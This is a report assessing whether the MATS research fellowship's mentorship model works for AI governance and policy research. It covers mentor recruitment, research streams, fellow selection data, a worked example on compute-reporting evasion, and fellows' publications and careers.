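# MATS governance and strategy streams: does the mentorship model suit policy research?

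## What MATS is and how it came to include governance

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, with experienced researchers who mentor them for ten to twelve weeks. It has offices in Berkeley, California, and London, and by its own count has had 631 participants since late 2021. It began with alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for some years nearly all its mentors were technical researchers. It now also takes fellows who study AI governance, meaning how governments, companies and international bodies control AI and how they should.

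The mentorship model developed around technical work, where a fellow can often run an experiment within weeks and a mentor can see fairly quickly whether it produced anything useful. Policy research may not work the same way. The model suits it only if enough people with the right experience will mentor, a useful policy project fits into the time, MATS can tell good policy fellows from weak ones, and the work then reaches decision-makers or at least leads the fellow into a policy job. This report starts with mentors because for several years MATS could hardly find any in governance.

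The meaning of the initials MATS has changed. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described a trial for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, where ML stands for machine learning. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, did all the mentoring. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, later recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort. By 2024 the name had become "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and today *SERI MATS*, the programme's entry on the Alignment Forum, expands the letters as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Many MATS documents still use the word "scholar". MATS is now an independent charity and is no longer linked to SERI.

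### How the fellowship works

MATS admits fellows in cohorts, and each fellow belongs to a stream, which consists of a mentor or team of mentors, a research agenda, and the fellows working on it. MATS groups streams into broad tracks such as Policy and Governance. Fellows work full time on a research project, and MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Some mentors assign the project, some offer a short list, and others discuss ideas with the fellow until they find one that suits them both. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

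Each fellow also has a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning, deadlines and stalled work. MATS first tried the role in 2023 with one mentor's fellows and preferred it to the optional coaching it had offered before. It now employs several research managers who specialise in governance, two of them former US State Department staff. Research managers lighten mentors' work only modestly. In a MATS survey of mentors from the Winter 2023-24 cohort, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research management and gaining four productive hours.

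After the ten-week fellowship, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, with a stipend and further mentoring. In recent cohorts MATS has accepted roughly 80% of those who applied, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. In an account written for applicants in January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of all fellows continue, and estimated that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Most fellows therefore get far more than ten weeks, which weakens the objection that ten weeks is too short for policy work, provided that policy fellows extend at about the general rate. In August 2026 MATS also launched a Residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, including policy researchers.

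MATS planned Summer 2026 as its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of the selection data, counted 108 people who had accepted an offer. Many mentors share a stream and supervise projects together, so the planned figures do not mean that almost every fellow has their own mentor. The autumn cohort was MATS's first in that season, part of what MATS described as a move to three cohorts a year, and it added tracks for biosecurity and for founders of organisations. MATS's programme page, *Autumn 2026*, lists dates and streams but no target for the number of fellows.

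In its call for Summer 2026 applications, MATS offered housing, meals and travel in addition to a cash stipend. It has continued to offer all three since then, and the stipend has increased.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks, June to August | $15,000 in all | $12,000 in all |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, 28 September to 4 December | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
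| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month (non-technical streams) or $16,000 (technical streams) |

The computing budget pays for experiments on AI models, so a fellow writing a memo on export controls has little use for it. MATS acknowledged this when it set a lower maximum budget for non-technical streams in Winter 2027. For a policy fellow, the offer is the stipend, free housing and the people in the program.

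### The search for governance mentors

The Winter 2023-24 cohort, the fifth, had 63 fellows, and 44% of their research was in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In its retrospective on that cohort, MATS announced that it would set up an advisory board for choosing mentors, reduce the dominance of interpretability, support governance mentors, test more applicants on software engineering before mentors saw them, and change its discussion groups on AI safety strategy.

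MATS made a cautious commitment to governance, promising at least two mentors in technical governance for Summer 2024. Technical governance is technical research that supports rules and agreements, such as ways to verify how AI chips are used. The results from that summer would influence whether MATS continued with governance. MATS thought technical governance was the natural fit for its programme, but believed it could also host more traditional policy research.

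Akash, a commenter on the retrospective who works in AI policy, thought MATS was moving too slowly towards governance. In a survey, 23 fellows had named the organisations they most wanted to meet at a careers fair, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Akash argued that policy is more neglected because such companies can attract and pay for first-rate technical people far more easily than governments can. Akash also argued that MATS partly shapes the fellows' interests, since it picks the mentors and helps pick the fellows. ERA, another AI safety fellowship, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Akash wanted MATS to move close to that split, but acknowledged that working in policy might bias this view. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor at Google DeepMind, replied that the companies' safety teams are good places for junior researchers to learn. That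 may be true, but it doesn't settle how many governance mentors MATS should have.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-founder and now its chief executive, replied for MATS that it had been trying since Winter 2022-23 and had mostly been refused. In that first winter it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took fellows beyond the training phase that then preceded the research. For Summer 2023 it approached seven handpicked governance and strategy researchers, some of whom Akash had recommended, and one was interested. Another attempt for Winter 2023-24 had little success. MATS then wrote to 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security about the next two cohorts, asked them to pass the invitation on, and received seven more expressions of interest.

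By the time of the exchange, MATS listed four governance mentors for Summer 2024, or six counting two people who worked mainly on value alignment. That cohort had about 40 mentors and 90 fellows, according to *David Abecassis*, MATS's profile of one of the fellows, so roughly a tenth of the mentors worked on governance. According to Kidd, MATS was held back that summer by a shortage of willing mentors rather than money.

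He offered two reasons for the shortage. Other fellowships, including those run by RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Horizon, were already making good use of potential mentors. Governance researchers may also have stayed away because MATS had "alignment" in its name and operated in Berkeley among rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning and very concerned with AI risk, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. MATS was looking for ways to support researchers who did not want that association.

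If other fellowships already have the mentors, the whole field is short of them, and a mentor MATS gains may be one another programme loses. If the problem is reputation, the shortage is partly MATS's own doing, and Kidd's defence is closer to Akash's complaint than he acknowledged. Kidd cited no survey of the people who declined, and the recruitment figures can't show which explanation is right. They do confirm that MATS asked and people said no. One in seven for Summer 2023 is a low rate. The later figure of seven from 25 isn't comparable, because the 25 had passed the invitation to others and the seven had only expressed interest.

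### From scarce mentors to two tracks

For Winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but there were places for about 80. MATS could now turn mentors away, and it needed a way to choose among them in fields where its own staff were not experts.

MATS drew up a list of about 100 possible advisers and invited around 30, of whom 12 joined. Four of them worked on AI governance or policy, among other things. Advisers scored applicants from 1 to 10 and could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state how confident they were and declare conflicts of interest. MATS usually accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also chose some applicants averaging between 5 and 7 who would widen the range of research, and in neglected areas it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them. Most advisers reviewed only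 applicants in their own field, and the median applicant had four reviews, so a governance applicant's chances probably depended on very few people's judgement.

MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. One reader objected that outsiders could check little when MATS gave only aggregate figures about anonymous advisers. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers.

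Governance and strategy, then a single track, supplied 15 of the mentor applicants (17%) and six of the accepted mentors (16%), so the ratings barely changed its share. Two in five of its applicants became mentors, compared with about three in ten for interpretability and three in five for oversight and control, which is research on supervising AI systems and limiting the damage they can do. Its share of fellows was smaller, at eight out of 77 (10%). Governance mentors had an average of 1.3 fellows each, compared with 2.6 for interpretability mentors. MATS based the size of each stream on both the advisers' recommendations and the mentors' wishes, and the totals do not show which kept governance streams small.

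Still, nine people had applied to mentor in governance or strategy but had not become mentors, which doesn't match the situation Kidd had described. Overall interest kept growing, and 115 people applied to mentor in Summer 2025.

MATS then split the single track into two, and later changed what each covered. Applicants for Summer 2026 chose between Policy & Strategy and Technical Governance, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the wider analysis of the selection data. By the autumn, Policy and Governance covered rules, institutions and the technical means of enforcing rules, while Strategy and Forecasting was a separate track for research on how advanced AI may develop and which choices would change the outcome. MATS's *Policy and Governance*, the track's page for the autumn cohort, lists eight streams, and MATS listed eight under Strategy and Forecasting. At least two appear under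 both, so there are at most 14 different streams.

Fourteen streams is far more than the four mentors of Summer 2024, but some of the increase is relabelling. One of the Policy and Governance streams is about evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, and MATS might well have listed it under evaluations in 2024. A stream on dangerous biotechnology is listed under Strategy and Forecasting. The whole programme also grew, from about 40 mentors to 100, so the share working on governance may have risen much less than the number.

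The first premise therefore seems to hold for a programme of the present size, in that enough people are willing to mentor. Finding enough mentors for a much larger one would be hard. Had MATS given two thirds of its Summer 2026 places to governance, as ERA did in 2024, it would have needed about 60 mentors for 80 fellows, at 1.3 fellows each. Research managers cannot close that gap by saving each mentor a few hours. If Kidd was right about the rival fellowships, MATS would also have to find many of those 60 among people who already mentor elsewhere. The premise requires knowledge as well as willingness, because a fellow who wants to influence a ministry or a regulator needs a mentor who knows how one works, and a count of streams does not show how many of the mentors do.

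## Who mentors and what fellows work on

Some MATS mentors have government experience. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was previously a director in the Australian prime minister's department, according to MATS's *Janet Egan*, the page for one of her streams. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, had a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to MATS's *TAIGR*. Other mentors have worked mainly in think tanks and research groups. How much government experience matters depends on the project. A fellow studying whether a chip's power use reveals what it is computing needs an engineer, while one drafting a proposal for Congress needs somebody who knows how congressional committees work.

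### Three kinds of research

Technical governance uses computer science and engineering to make rules workable. Fellows write software, run experiments or study hardware, and they produce papers and technical specifications for standards bodies, AI companies' governance teams and government testing institutes. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk at an AI policy conference, Lennart Heim (2025) described the field more broadly, including research on where frontier AI is heading, much of which MATS would class as forecasting.

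Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American policy research organisation, mentors a stream on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. If states agreed to release powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security, each would want evidence that the others had done those evaluations. Baker's MATS page, *Mauricio Baker*, describes verification problems small enough for a fellow to work on. In one, an untrusted user trains a model on a cluster of chips with trusted system software, and the fellow looks for a way to confirm that the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are stored in memory where the user claims. In another, the fellow models how a chip's power use varies with the share of its computing capacity that a program uses,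 which might let an inspector estimate that share from electricity readings.

Policy analysis is the study of what governments, regulators or companies should do, and which institutions would do it. Fellows compare laws and regulatory systems, work out how a proposed institution would operate, and write memos, reports or comments on draft regulations for officials, legislators and their advisers. Dave Banerjee's stream, for instance, is about keeping checks and balances intact as governments adopt AI. His MATS page describes the worry that federal agencies will use AI to act faster than Congress can oversee them. One project proposed there is an automated auditor that could examine an agency's conduct while protecting private information. Projects usually end in a public report, and some involve talking to policymakers directly.

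Another stream, which MATS advertised earlier in 2026, was about federal insurance for AI disasters. Its mentor expected the US government to end up paying for such a disaster whether or not it had planned to, and wanted fellows to design the insurance in advance. A badly designed scheme would subsidise AI companies instead of making them pay for the risks they create. Fellows could use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape incentives, or take a less mathematical version of the project.

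Fellows in strategy and forecasting look further ahead. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, the track's page for autumn 2026, lists quantitative forecasts, scenarios, models of competition between states, and tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis. MATS intends this work for AI companies' strategy teams, national security analysts, and the funders and policymakers who make long-range decisions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mentors fellows who write new scenarios, improve its forecasting models or work out policies for the futures it describes. Two fellows helped Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) build a model of when AI will surpass human abilities, though the team concedes that much about the subject is guesswork. Forethought, a small research organisation, offers more speculative questions. MATS's *Forethought* suggests studying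 when people should hand power to superhuman AI and whether they could pay a misaligned AI to help them.

Many streams mix these kinds of work. Baker's also offers a project on tracking AI's effect on jobs, which might produce a draft survey and a budget for an organisation able to run it. MATS's *Systems Security* lists the verification stream among its security research. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine mentor a stream on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work, without a sudden seizure of power. The projects suggested in MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* are a formal model of how this happens, which is mostly theory; policy remedies for mass unemployment that would last longer than a universal basic income; and engineering work to prolong the period in which people and AI work better together than AI alone.

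These differences matter in a short fellowship mainly because they affect how soon a fellow can discover a mistake. If a method for checking the contents of a chip's memory doesn't work, a test on real hardware can show it within days. Nobody can test a plan for congressional oversight that way, so the fellow depends on criticism from people who know Congress. It may take years to find out that a forecast for 2030 is wrong, though a mentor can check its reasoning and data immediately. Technical governance therefore fits most easily into a ten-week project. In the other two kinds of work, the mentor has to do much of the checking.

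### Supervision in practice

How much a mentor can check depends partly on time. The minimum is an hour a week, which is 2.5% of a fellow's 40-hour week, or ten hours over a ten-week programme. Mentors' time varies a good deal between streams.

| Stream | Meetings | Choice of project | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | About an hour a week in all, shared if the fellows work as a team | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas; fellows can propose their own | Usually a paper posted online |
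| Egan | Weekly, with written feedback | They agree a topic, then the fellow leads | Policy research, in some projects with recommendations to the US government |
| Drago and Laine | Two half-hour meetings a week, one with each mentor | Fellow refines one of three suggestions or proposes another; mentors approve it | Something to comment on every week |
| AI Futures Project | Weekly, with messages in between | Mentors and fellow discuss ideas | Scenarios, forecasts or policy proposals |
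| Casper | More than two hours a week, one to one | Mentor and fellow refine ideas together | Openly published research |

Casper's fellows get at least twice the minimum. Baker's may get less individual attention than an hour suggests, although Baker also gives detailed comments on research plans and drafts. That written feedback may help policy fellows more than another meeting would, since most of what they produce is writing. According to MATS, most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, but those meetings don't replace a specialist's judgement on the argument.

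Choosing a project can take the first two weeks of a ten-week programme, leaving eight for research and writing. In the less mathematical version of the insurance stream, fellows try out several projects in the first week and settle on one in the second. A stream on coordination between China and the West gives fellows a shortlist in the first week, and they also decide in the second. Drago and Laine start part of this work before admission by asking applicants to refine a proposal or offer one of their own. This seems a sensible way to protect research time in a short programme, though it favours applicants who already know the subject.

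Distance can also limit mentorship. Baker works in Washington and meets fellows remotely, while MATS says that most fellows take part from Berkeley. At least three of the Policy and Governance streams for Winter 2027 have Washington mentors, according to the list in MATS's *AI Futures Project*. Video calls are good enough for discussing a draft but a poor way to meet a mentor's colleagues or sit in on a briefing, which may be among the main benefits of a Washington mentor for someone who hopes to work in policy. MATS decides case by case whether a fellow may work remotely and gives weight to the mentor's preference, so some fellows could presumably spend the programme in Washington, though they would see less of the other fellows.

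Fellows in the Policy and Governance track must produce something concrete by the end of the program. MATS's examples include memos, regulatory comments, technical specifications, comparative analyses and peer-reviewed research. The research plan and symposium talk are less specific to policy. For Winter 2024-25, MATS wanted the plan to name a danger and explain how the work would help reduce it, and fellows gave the ten-minute talk to the Berkeley AI safety community. A policy fellow writing for a regulator had to reach that regulator separately, most likely through their mentor.

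### The mentors of Winter 2024-25

Egan was one of six mentors MATS listed under Governance & Strategy for Winter 2024-25, which ran from 6 January to 14 March 2025. Timothy Fist, a former machine learning engineer, worked at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and was an adjunct at CNAS. Lisa Thiergart was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The speaker list in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* shows that she had moved to the Institute for Security and Technology by May 2025. David Krueger led a research group at Cambridge. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo mentored together for the AI Futures Project.

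Fist's projects were almost entirely technical governance. In MATS's *AI Governance*, where mentors described their projects, Fist proposed methods for cloud companies to tell whether a customer was training a large model, adjusting an existing one, using one, or doing something unrelated to AI. Follow-up projects would keep those methods accurate as hardware and software changed, or as customers tried to disguise their activity. Another project would design unforgeable identity codes for chips to help officials trace smuggled hardware.

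Egan's projects for a later cohort were closer to policy analysis. They included finding out how much access Chinese developers have to advanced chips through the cloud, mapping where companies build data centres and why, and identifying which AI risks the United States and China could realistically cooperate on. The AI Futures Project proposed work building on *AI 2027* for autumn 2026, and for winter 2027 it has added domestic regulation and versions of its policy plans for governments with less political will.

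Few of these mentors require policy experience. For Winter 2024-25, MATS told governance applicants that a government job, a technical background or strong writing could prepare them as well as earlier policy research could. Egan later asked for people who had already explored technical subjects in depth and wanted to explain them to policymakers. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group looks for clear reasoning and writing, independence and an ability to learn fast. Baker sets no firm requirements. Casper asks for more, a record of taking academic research from first idea to publication mostly alone. The exception is Nico Miailhe, founder of the AI policy think tank The Future Society, who wanted at least two to three years in AI governance. MATS advertised Miailhe's project, a test of AI systems' cognitive abilities that could guide regulation, on the same page as Fist's, but did not include Miailhe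 among the six mentors it listed for the winter. The other mentors seem willing to teach much of the policy themselves, which makes their limited hours more of a constraint.

### A worked example: compute structuring

One of Fist's questions shows how much a fellow could accomplish. US law requires banks to report transactions above a certain size, and some customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid attention. Fist expected AI developers to split up training runs for the same reason, and called this compute structuring.

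The reporting threshold Fist had in mind came from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers had to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that chips perform), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Fist wanted cloud companies, which rent out chips, to file their own reports as an independent check on the developers' reports.

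A developer could split a training run of 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold, into four equal jobs of 7.5×10^25 operations, each 25% below the threshold. Different cloud companies could run the jobs one after another, each continuing to train the model from the last, or at the same time on different portions of the data, exchanging updates. Either way, no cloud company would see a job large enough to report. The developer may well still owe the government a report, since four linked jobs arguably make up one training run, but there would be no cloud company report to check independently whether it had complied.

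MATS published two possible remedies with the question. For jobs run in sequence, cloud companies could report jobs by speed instead of total size. If the whole run takes 100 days, it performs about 3.5×10^19 operations a second. Four consecutive 25-day jobs would run at the same speed, so a rule covering anything faster than 10^19 operations a second would catch all of them. A regulator comparing the reports could also notice that each job began as another ended. The rule fails if the jobs run side by side, because each then lasts 100 days at about 8.7×10^18 operations a second, just under the limit. For that case, Fist suggested restricting the connections between clusters so that exchanging updates would be too slow or expensive to be worthwhile.

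In ten weeks, a fellow could use public information to list the main evasion routes, work out what traces each would leave, and draft a reporting rule supported by calculations like these. Choosing the right limit is harder, because only the cloud companies know how many ordinary customers run jobs faster than 10^19 operations a second, and therefore how many false alarms the rule would cause. A fellow could also build software that recognises training runs and try it on their own jobs. But cloud companies deliberately see little of what their customers do, and only the companies' records would show whether they see enough for the software to work. Combining reports from competing companies would need a regulator with the power to demand them, and probably checks on customers' identities too.

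Two fellows, Kryś and Sharma, did take up the subject with Egan. They described structuring as one of several risks from training that developers spread over many sites, and argued that export controls would remain useful. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, credits them with a taxonomy of the risks but notes that they did not assess whether large-scale evasion was feasible or which countermeasures would work. Rahman then assessed both with a simulation based on published experiments, so even this didn't require a cloud company's data. Rahman found that newer training methods need so little communication between sites that slow connections are only a modest obstacle, which counts against Fist's second remedy. Rahman recommends that governments register clusters above set levels of computing power or memory, and support this with chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

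President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, when a fellow working on Fist's question would have been starting the third week of the winter cohort. The revocation left no use for a memo on how federal officials should apply the 10^26 threshold, or for the plan to have cloud companies check the reports that the order required. The analysis of evasion was still valid, because developers can evade any threshold of this type by splitting a training run. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^25 operations, so the developer in the example would need at least 30 jobs instead of four to stay within that limit. California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, also uses 10^26, with penalties of up to $1 million. Both laws place duties on developers, so a fellow who switched to either would still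 have had to argue for independent reports from cloud companies.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* uses the revoked order to argue that rules which depend on a cooperative executive are brittle. A mentor could therefore steer fellows towards statutes, or towards problems that several governments share. For example, a memo on structuring that lost its federal readers in January 2025 could still have been useful in California that year. In one autumn 2026 stream of MATS's Policy and Governance track, fellows work on this difficulty directly by mapping out scenarios and preparing policies for times when governments become ready to act.

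## How fellows are chosen and what they go on to do

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. Most of what is known about the new process comes from *MATS fellow selection*, dated 10 May 2026 and written to help MATS design its autumn selection. It draws on MATS's internal records with names removed, including applications, mentors' ratings of fellows and an alumni survey. It is unsigned, and an AI coding assistant may have produced some of it, since it includes a note that details of a data fault were "saved to project memory". The tables are more useful than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them, but even the tables don't always agree. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 804 people at the final stage, while *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059.

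### From application to offer

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose the tracks that interested them. A language model screened out about one in ten. Language models then scored the rest against written rubrics, and MATS used the scores to decide who advanced. The finalists applied to particular streams, which could interview them or set a work test, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. Mentors made the final choice, mostly from applicants who had advanced on the automated scores.

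| Track chosen | Applied | Reached final stage (share of applicants) | Ranked by a stream (share of finalists) | Offered a place (share of applicants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 (45%) | 30 (15%) | 17 (3.8%) |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 (42%) | 25 (16%) | 20 (5.4%) |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 (38%) | 147 (23%) | 107 (6.4%) |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 (36%) | 189 (24%) | 126 (5.7%) |

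People who chose a policy track reached the final stage slightly more often than those who chose Empirical, the track for experiments on AI models. Streams then ranked a much smaller share of the policy finalists than of the Empirical ones. This could be because the policy applicants were weaker or because there were too few places. In Policy & Strategy, 13 of the 30 ranked applicants got no offer (43%), compared with 40 of 147 in Empirical (27%), which suggests a shortage of places. But in Technical Governance only five of 25 got no offer (20%), and all of these numbers are small.

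Applicants could choose several tracks, and the table counts them under each one, so its rates are not the odds of getting into a policy stream. The offers for all five tracks add up to 186, although MATS made only 126. Some 234 people chose both policy tracks. MATS made 107 of its offers to people who had chosen Empirical and only 19 to people who had not, so a few of the 17 people offered places under Policy & Strategy may well have joined a technical stream. Of the 520 applicants who did not choose Empirical, 3.7% received an offer, though some of them wanted theory or computing infrastructure rather than policy.

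### The policy rubric

The rubric for empirical applicants combines research skills, technical execution (machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) and soft skills. For policy applicants, MATS replaced technical execution with analytical communication. MATS scales both groups' research scores by the relevance of their experience. Empirical applicants have one multiplier, which counts directly relevant experience in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%, so a research score of 8 from a distant field falls to 4.8. Policy applicants have two, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance. Using two seems sensible for a field that takes both lawyers and engineers, and few applicants were distant on both counts.

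MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* tests the rubric by pairing applicants whom a stream ranked with applicants whom no stream ranked, and counting how often the ranked one had the higher score. This happened in 71% of pairs for Policy & Strategy and 75% for Technical Governance, compared with 82% for the empirical rubric and 50% expected by chance. The policy figures are imprecise because so few applicants were ranked, and the 95% confidence interval for Policy & Strategy runs from 58% to 81%.

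Part of this success is circular. Streams ranked only finalists, and the scores helped decide who became a finalist, so most low scorers could not be ranked. Among empirical finalists alone, the figure falls from 82% to 68%. The policy figures also cover all applicants, so they have the same flaw. A similar fall would leave Policy & Strategy at about 57%, not much better than chance.

Research scores were the best predictor of which applicants were ranked. The sample had 423 policy applicants, 32 of them ranked. When a ranked applicant was paired with an unranked one, the research score alone put the ranked applicant ahead 79% of the time, compared with 66% for analytical communication and 61% for soft skills. The commentary calls the results for research and analytical communication similar, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. No stream ranked any of the 91 applicants with low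 research ratings, so the rubric seems useful for identifying people who aren't ready.

Choosing among the others is harder. Eighty-two policy applicants took a writing test, and their scores barely distinguished those whom streams ranked from the rest (53%, with an interval from 38% to 69%). This is disappointing, because most fellows in the field spend the programme writing. It may only mean that the test-takers were already similar, or that mentors paid more attention to other evidence.

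A ranking records what mentors thought before the fellow arrived. Mentors had not yet rated the Summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared, but MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with mentors' later ratings for three earlier cohorts. Application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. These cohorts were mostly technical, so applications could predict ratings better or worse for policy fellows.

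The ratings are an incomplete measure of policy work. Mentors scored fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow could score well on all four even if no official would ever use their report. So MATS can probably keep out weak policy applicants, but it has little evidence that it picks the best of the rest.

### What fellows have published

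The fellows' work is better evidence. The four examples below cover technical governance, policy analysis and strategy. They are classified by subject because MATS's publication entries do not give the fellows' tracks.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Two MATS fellows, Leon Staufer and Mick Yang, co-wrote it, and the mentor Stephen Casper was one of the senior authors. The team started with 95 candidates and kept those that were autonomous enough, were either widely used or made by an important developer, and were open to the public. It then recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents and correspondence with the companies. A second person checked every entry.

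Of the 240 entries about safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document specific to the agent rather than the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is failing and that governments may need to require reporting. They did not test the agents, so a company with a blank entry may have run tests and kept them private. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies gave substantive comments.

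The Index suits a team with junior members because the work divides into 1,350 small entries that somebody else can check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it on the spread of AI agents and on the growing number of incidents involving them. The Consensus sets out research priorities, not rules, and a citation is weak evidence of influence, but the other three examples appear to have achieved less.

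The second example is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which came from Mauricio Baker's verification stream and which MATS lists among its fellows' work. The fellows Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham and their mentor tried to tell from a datacentre's electricity use whether someone was training a large model there. Training repeats the same step many times, which gives the power draw a rhythm. The rhythm drifts, so they used an algorithm that follows the most likely path of a changing signal.

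On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needed only two meter readings a second. The team then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of computation in each step enormously. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, hiding a run this way also took roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. An inspectorate would want to see the method work in a real data centre before relying on it, and the paper came out only in October 2026, so it is too early to expect official use. The fellows seem to have continued with the subject, since two authors with the initials TK and EG thank MATS in *Can Power Draw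 Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

Four fellows, Jacob Charnock, Raja Mehta Moreno, Justin Miller and William Anderson, wrote the policy analysis. AI companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, either before selling them or without selling them at all, and outsiders have little oversight of this. Earlier work had argued for transparency in general terms, but the fellows specified what companies should disclose in four areas. Fellows can do this kind of work without access to a company, and a legislator could take wording directly from the result. However, no experiment can show that they chose the right disclosures. A company or regulator would have to try them, and there is no sign yet that one has.

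The fourth piece is closer to strategy. Casper and five co-authors, including the fellows Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, wrote a pre-mortem on the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. A pre-mortem starts from an imagined failure and works backwards to its causes. They examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, sketch two scenarios, and finish with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. The predictions make the work easier to judge than most strategy papers, though they can be tested only after such an attack. The paper also appeared in October 2026 and has no apparent official use so far.

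Citations miss some kinds of influence, since a fellow's memo can change an official's mind without leaving a public trace. Other researchers' use of the work is easier to see, as when Rahman built on Kryś and Sharma's taxonomy of risks. There is no published count of the memos sent, comments filed or briefings given by policy fellows as a group, which would be more informative than a list of papers.

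MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports publications across the whole programme, by cohort and by whether fellows took an extension. From Winter 2023-24 to Summer 2025, 134 of the 179 fellows who extended had at least one publication (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who did not extend (59%). The extra time presumably helped, but MATS also gives extensions to fellows whose mentors endorse them, and those fellows might have published more anyway.

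The fellows' accounts support the case for more time. In its retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all the fellows it heard from wanted to continue because they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. About three quarters of the 36 fellows eventually released a paper, post or code. Mentors were less involved during the extension, and research managers filled some of the gap. This seems to have worked well enough for the technical fellows who made up that cohort. Policy fellows depend more on their mentors' criticism, so the same arrangement could serve them less well.

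### Careers after MATS

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, or a significant part of its value, for 72% of respondents, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The value they placed on other fellows is a point against letting policy fellows spend the programme in Washington.

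All of these alumni finished before the governance streams grew, so the survey can't show how policy fellows fare. Some technical fellows were already heading for policy, though. One respondent wanted to "continue to work on AI policy in the US government". Another was considering a move into governance because the field seemed to lack technical knowledge.

Job results were less encouraging in the follow-up to the 2024 extension. Of the 18 fellows who answered five months later, 61% were working full time on AI safety, and three had no job. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow doing so as planned. It blamed this partly on the small number of safety jobs and partly on fellows having no backup plan.

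A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. They chose whether to take part, and successful alumni were probably more likely to do so. MATS's figures on their employers look wrong. Among the 18 respondents who had most recently finished the Summer 2025 extension, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Some people might count under both headings, but hardly all of them. The table of benefits is more believable:

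| What alumni said they gained | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

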